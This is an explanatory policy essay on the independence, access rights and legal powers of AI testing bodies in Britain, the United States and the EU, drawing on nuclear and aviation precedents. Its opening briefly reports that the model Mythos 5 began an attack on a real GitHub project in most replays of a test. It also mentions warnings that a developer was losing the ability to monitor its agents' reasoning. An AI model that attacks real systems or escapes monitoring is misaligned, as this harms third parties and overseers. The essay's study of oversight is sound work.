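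Relations with Anthropic seem to have survived. On 23 October the company and the institute published a review of the July incident, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic replayed the test from a point shortly before the attack, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Neither side had much to gain from publishing that figure, which counts in favour of the partnership.

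Britain recovered its general access within about six weeks, but it did so through diplomacy. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The episode also shows that UK AISI needs the consent of both the developer and, in practice, the developer's government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects this dependence to get worse because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious".

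### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need to talk to people who know where the problems are, and the developer controls those people's jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

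Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, as CNBC (2026) also reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the company had really fired him for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

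Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its fullest reply, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. The company gave no details, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

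The two accounts overlap. OpenAI's alleged policy violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The dispute is about whether the researchers told evaluators, or anyone else, something they had no right to share. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for that, and publishing the evidence might reveal the secrets again, but if the company withholds the evidence, outsiders cannot check its account.

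Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. It didn't, and METR joined the programme for outside evaluators that OpenAI announced in November. The effect on other employees may last longer. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that is true, some of them will say less to evaluators, whoever is right about the dismissals.

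These evaluators were private, but UK AISI relies on the same kind of conversation. A written list of what staff may discuss with evaluators would make it safer for them to talk and easier for a company to show that someone had disclosed more than allowed. Existing law gives employees only partial protection. California protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, which could include CAISI, but not those who talk to METR, and probably not those who talk to a foreign institute.

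### What the European Commission can demand

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The European Union has gone furthest toward requiring it.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents a developer has supplied don't show whether it is following the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

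The office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can then require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline in its request. Before requesting access, the Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

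The Commission can appoint experts from the scientific panel or elsewhere to carry out the evaluations. They must have up-to-date technical expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A company such as Accenture, which builds AI systems for clients, would probably not qualify.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or recall its model.

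These powers are much stronger than UK AISI's, but the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when UK AISI does much of its work. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission may know about an unreleased model without having a clear right to test it. The Act might never apply to a model sold only to American organisations.

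The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any use of Article 92 so far, and Europe's known access to Anthropic's models came from negotiation. The Commission had access to the company's latest models by June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. But a month after the fines came into force, ENISA, like Britain, still didn't have the newest model, Mythos 5.1.

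### Britain and the United States

| | Evaluators' legal right to see a model | Access before release | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | By agreement; a legal right is doubtful | A fine |
| UK | No | By agreement | No penalty |
| US | No | By agreement | No set penalty, though the government has other ways to restrict a model |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe UK AISI as highly effective but dependent on the goodwill of the leading developers (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In a September 2026 letter, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Around the start of December, the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help, according to 10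 Downing Street.

In the United States, the government's formal powers and its behaviour don't match. An executive order signed in June 2026 gave it no way to stop a release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

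That same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. Officials insist that companies take part voluntarily, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this claim with the treatment of Anthropic.

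An American developer that refused to cooperate with CAISI would therefore risk action by the White House or the Commerce Department, even though no law requires cooperation. Both can act for reasons unrelated to CAISI's findings. Outsiders also can't tell what the companies have agreed to provide. The government shared its framework for reviewing models before release only with participating companies, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, and CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments.

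### Does compulsion make companies less candid?

Defenders of voluntary access worry that a company facing an enforcer would hand over only what the law requires. It couldn't easily withhold the model, but it could keep quiet about an engineer's doubts, a half-finished safeguard or a weakness nobody had written down. These were some of the most useful things developers shared with government testers in 2025.

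EU law gives developers a reason to be cautious, because the Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. An engineer's guess about where a filter is weakest might help a tester a lot, but a lawyer would hesitate to let the engineer put it in writing.

There is little direct evidence from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI were unusually open with testers who had no power over them, but nobody has seen how they would treat the same testers under a law. The voluntary system has not guaranteed candour either. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and OpenAI chose which of its employees Apollo could interview.

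Aviation offers better evidence that people withhold information from an enforcer. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems. A year later it had NASA collect the reports instead, because it expected people to speak more freely to an agency with no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

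The comparison isn't exact, since a pilot fears losing a personal licence while a developer mostly fears fines, lawsuits and lost sales. But the FAA got candour without giving up its inspectors or its power to punish, and airlines still have to report accidents. American banking law deals with another part of the problem by letting a bank show its supervisors confidential legal advice without losing the right to keep it from people who sue the bank.

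### A legal minimum with voluntary work above it

Governments could combine the two approaches in AI. A law might require developers to give evaluators the finished model and a helpful-only version at least 20 working days before release. It might also let evaluators publish their conclusions, with redactions only on grounds listed in the law. Sharing design documents and early prototypes, and holding weekly calls with engineers, would stay voluntary. If a developer refused access that the law required, evaluators would report it to a separate regulator. They wouldn't pass on what engineers told them in confidence unless it revealed a serious danger.

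A law requiring disclosure seems unlikely to make developers share only the required minimum about technical flaws, because they would still benefit from the testers' help. They might become more guarded about management failures, such as executives ignoring a warning. But there is little sign that they volunteer much of that information now, so the law would put less voluntary disclosure at risk than its critics fear.

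The exception for serious dangers would be hard to write. Engineers will treat every conversation as a report to the regulator if the exception is broad, but a narrow one could leave officials knowing about a dangerous flaw for weeks while the company delayed the repair.

Such a law would do more for CAISI than for UK AISI. Congress could bind the American companies that make most of the leading models, whether or not they sold a model abroad. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the developer of a product like Gemini a real incentive to comply. But Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers in September, so the threat of losing them would have had little effect. And if the US government had turned its request into an order, Anthropic couldn't have complied with a British law without breaking American law.

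## Independence from the government's own interests

A law that guaranteed evaluators access to models would not protect them from the government that employs them. Ministers may want AI companies to build data centres in their country, military planners may want the most capable models for themselves, and a press office may want to avoid controversy. A government can serve these interests without changing a finding. It can replace the director of the evaluators' institute, tell staff which risks to study, leave the institute out of important decisions or keep its reports private.

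Governments can also want harsh findings. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business but used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. An official testing Anthropic's models that month could have felt pressure to be harsh.

### CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday, and by Thursday the White House had pushed him out, according to a Washington Post report quoted on longform.social. The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. One source said some senior White House figures had not known about the choice in advance.

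*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder version, in which the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. In both accounts Burns lost the job within days, but they differ on whether the White House or the department made the decision.

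Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the reported concern was only about Anthropic. If the Post's sources are right, officials were less worried about ties to developers in general than about ties to a developer the President was fighting with. It is still reasonable to worry about a former Anthropic employee judging Anthropic's models.

Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over. In May, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI security. Trump signed the order on 2 June. About a week later, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others instructed CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government implemented the order.

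The reports of both instructions come from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose story the Hindustan Times carried. A White House spokeswoman, in the reply the Journal quoted, praised Cairncross and neither confirmed nor denied the instructions. Some officials saw the halt as a bid for control rather than a security measure, because they thought the executive order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

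The evidence that the centre stopped publishing is stronger than the evidence for why it stopped. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that publication had stopped, and reported that Congress had begun asking why in August. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had called for more of the centre's work in *CAISI Letter* (2026), arguing that high-quality research by CAISI's experts helps American companies compete. He sent copies to the commerce secretary, the White House chief of staff and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

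In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned later that month. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would be acting head. The administration did not explain why Fall had left.

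On 29 September Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (Executive Gov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The centre's new name, CAISSI, presumably follows from that order.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story of 12 October, cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said that, six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. That would be around the time Burns lost his job.

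In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. All the sources for the move and the reporting line are unnamed, but different outlets seem to have spoken to different people, which makes the basic claim more credible. An informal arrangement is harder to check because there may be no document stating whether a White House official can delay a test or edit a report.

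The evidence for the refusal to release documents is stronger because it comes from a letter from Cairncross's office itself. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act over its voluntary framework for testing models, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

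The centre's role was still unclear in December. On the 3rd, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord on AI in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention a role for CAISSI. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders.

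### Accurate reports, misleading record

Before the halt, some of CAISI's best-known public work was on Chinese models. It compared DeepSeek with leading American systems in 2025, and NDTV also lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An administration that wants American AI to dominate has a reason to like such reports.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose an institute tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds serious flaws in three of each. It publishes all ten Chinese results but sends the American ones privately to the developers. Readers see a 30% failure rate for Chinese models and no results for American ones, so many will conclude that only the Chinese models have a problem.

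Such a difference can have innocent reasons. Chinese developers who put their models online for anyone to download can't object to a test, while American developers share unreleased models in confidence. But a government that wanted to flatter its own industry would produce much the same record, and outsiders would have trouble telling which explanation was right.

### The British ministry's two jobs

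DSIT has been responsible for UK AISI while also signing memoranda with companies that UK AISI tests, covering start-ups, data centres and public services. A minister about to announce a developer's new data centre has a reason to hope the institute doesn't publish a damaging report on that developer the same week.

The conflict-of-interest clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum reassures Google's rivals for government contracts, but it doesn't stop a minister who wants Google to invest from influencing a test result.

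Ministers have also decided what the institute studies. In February 2025, on the day they announced the memorandum with Anthropic, they gave the institute its present name and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities, and a small staff has good reason to concentrate on the most severe dangers. But evaluators are unlikely to report problems in areas that ministers have told them not to focus on.

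There is no public evidence that DSIT has softened a finding, and UK AISI published its critical reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while the government was courting both companies. Such work has some protection because the institute's staff are civil servants, whose code requires honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and because parliamentary committees can question its leaders in public. The institute also publishes regularly, so journalists and MPs would probably notice if it stopped.

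These protections are real but mostly informal. No Act of Parliament sets out the institute's task, secures its budget or gives its director a fixed term. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate to make it an arm's-length body. That would have put some distance between its staff and ministers, but the institute has remained inside government. The directors' letter to the Prime Minister in November became public at his request, and a prime minister who disliked it could have kept it private.

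Freedom of information law helps a little. Anyone can ask a British department for documents, but the department can withhold material if releasing it would harm national security or commercial interests. Those exemptions could cover much of what the institute learns about an unreleased model.

### What closeness can bring

Some people welcome the centre's move towards the White House because it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The centre badly needs money, and its budget stayed flat from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI would benefit from more funding. If the centre's leaders do report to him, he will have a stronger reason to argue for its budget.

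Closeness to political officials can also give an evaluator's findings more effect. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its launch. An evaluator who can reach the officials making such requests may influence a release more than one who publishes a careful report weeks later. An unnamed White House official gave a similar reason for the October plan, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. In Britain, a minister's lobbying may have helped UK AISI regain access to American models.

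The argument for secrecy also has some merit. Publishing only the result of an evaluation, without instructions for an attack, can still help an enemy. If evaluators report that one unreleased model is far better than its rivals at breaking into power grids, a hostile intelligence service learns which model to steal.

This is a good reason to withhold some reports, or parts of them, but not to stop publishing altogether. If anyone can download a model, attackers can test it themselves, so a public warning helps defenders most. UK AISI's summaries also show that evaluators can describe a danger without revealing the method. By November the American halt had lasted five months with no end date, which made it hard to tell whether it was temporary.

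### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has separated the promotion of a technology from the oversight of its safety before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe. These duties came into conflict. In 1965 the AEC decided not to publish an updated study of the harm a reactor accident could do, whose results were more alarming than the original's, and the public didn't see the papers until 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own scientists revealed doubts, which the AEC had played down, about reactors' emergency cooling systems.

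Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It moved research and promotion to a new energy agency, which became part of the Energy Department three years later, and gave responsibility for safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the law limits a president's grounds for removing them.

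The split removed the clearest conflict, but attitudes were slower to change. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC. An AI institute that moved to a different agency with the same staff might have the same difficulty, at least for a few years.

Congress also left nuclear weapons out of the reform. The NRC had no authority over the factories that made warheads, so the government went on supervising itself there, and serious contamination at several sites came to light in the 1980s. A similar limit could matter more for AI, because warhead factories and power stations are separate places, while the same AI model can serve both military and civilian users. An exemption for national security could therefore cover most of the models that CAISI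 exists to test.

Commissioners have also turned out to be less protected than they seem. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the President had given no cause. When Congress separates two agencies, the same president still oversees both.

Even with these limits, the 1974 reform moved safety staff away from officials whose job was to promote the industry. The reported plan for CAISSI would do the opposite, because Kratsios's office helps run an agenda meant to speed up American AI. The nearest British equivalent of the 1974 reform would be to house UK AISI outside whichever department negotiates with developers over investment. This could weaken the institute's bargaining position, because Google DeepMind promised the institute priority access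 in the same agreement that offered Google a closer relationship with the rest of the government.

### Proposals for legal protection

The most advanced American proposal is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. He wants continuity and thinks it unhealthy for each new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. It would provide $20 million a year, although Obernolte believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

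A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might make it harder to move its leaders to the White House. How much it protected CAISI would depend on the tasks it listed. Kratsios supports putting CAISI into law, but he said in January that it should focus on what NIST is really good at, meaning standards. A law with that focus could make CAISI permanent while leaving the testing of unreleased models optional. Even a broad statute would not have saved Burns's job unless it also protected the director.

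A fixed term would help there, but only if the law also barred presidents from dismissing the director for political reasons. FBI directors have ten-year terms, and presidents have still removed them. Hanson's dismissal shows that written limits may not be enough either, and the Supreme Court has recently given presidents more freedom to remove heads of agencies. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending for Parliament, is a stronger model. That official serves a single ten-year term, which ministers can't end without a vote of both Houses.

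Congress could also impose a duty to publish, though recent experience at the Pentagon suggests that this needs careful drafting. By law, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must put its annual reports online. In 2026 it moved the whole collection behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern may be sincere, but the collection included reports that had been public for years, and in May 2025 the defence secretary had ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and almost 80% of its budget.

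A duty to publish can fail if the agency that must publish the reports also decides what is too dangerous to release. A better rule would require the agency to send every full report to the relevant committees of Congress automatically and to release a public version by a deadline. The institute could also publish a list of the models it had tested, with dates, and mark the ones whose reports it was withholding. The list would give attackers very little useful information, but it would show whether the withheld reports were mostly about one country's or one company's models.

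Congress will soon be better placed to ask for such reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. A committee with subpoena power could demand the assessments that CAISI has completed since June. But such oversight depends on who wins elections, so it is a poor substitute for a standing rule.

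Another bill would solve the problem of access but make evaluations less independent of the government's interests. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with the option of 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

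The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, which sometimes involves exploiting flaws in software. If the agency discovered that a model was unusually good at finding such flaws, it might want to use that ability as well as warn people about it. A civilian institute that doesn't gather intelligence has less reason to keep the discovery secret.

Evaluators who answer to a different government are another safeguard. In November, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a testing programme run by New York State, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a public-private partnership worth $500 million. A White House official can't order it to stop publishing. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so its scientists won't get access to a model before release unless the developer chooses to give it to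 them. They will also depend on a governor with her own hopes for the state's AI industry.
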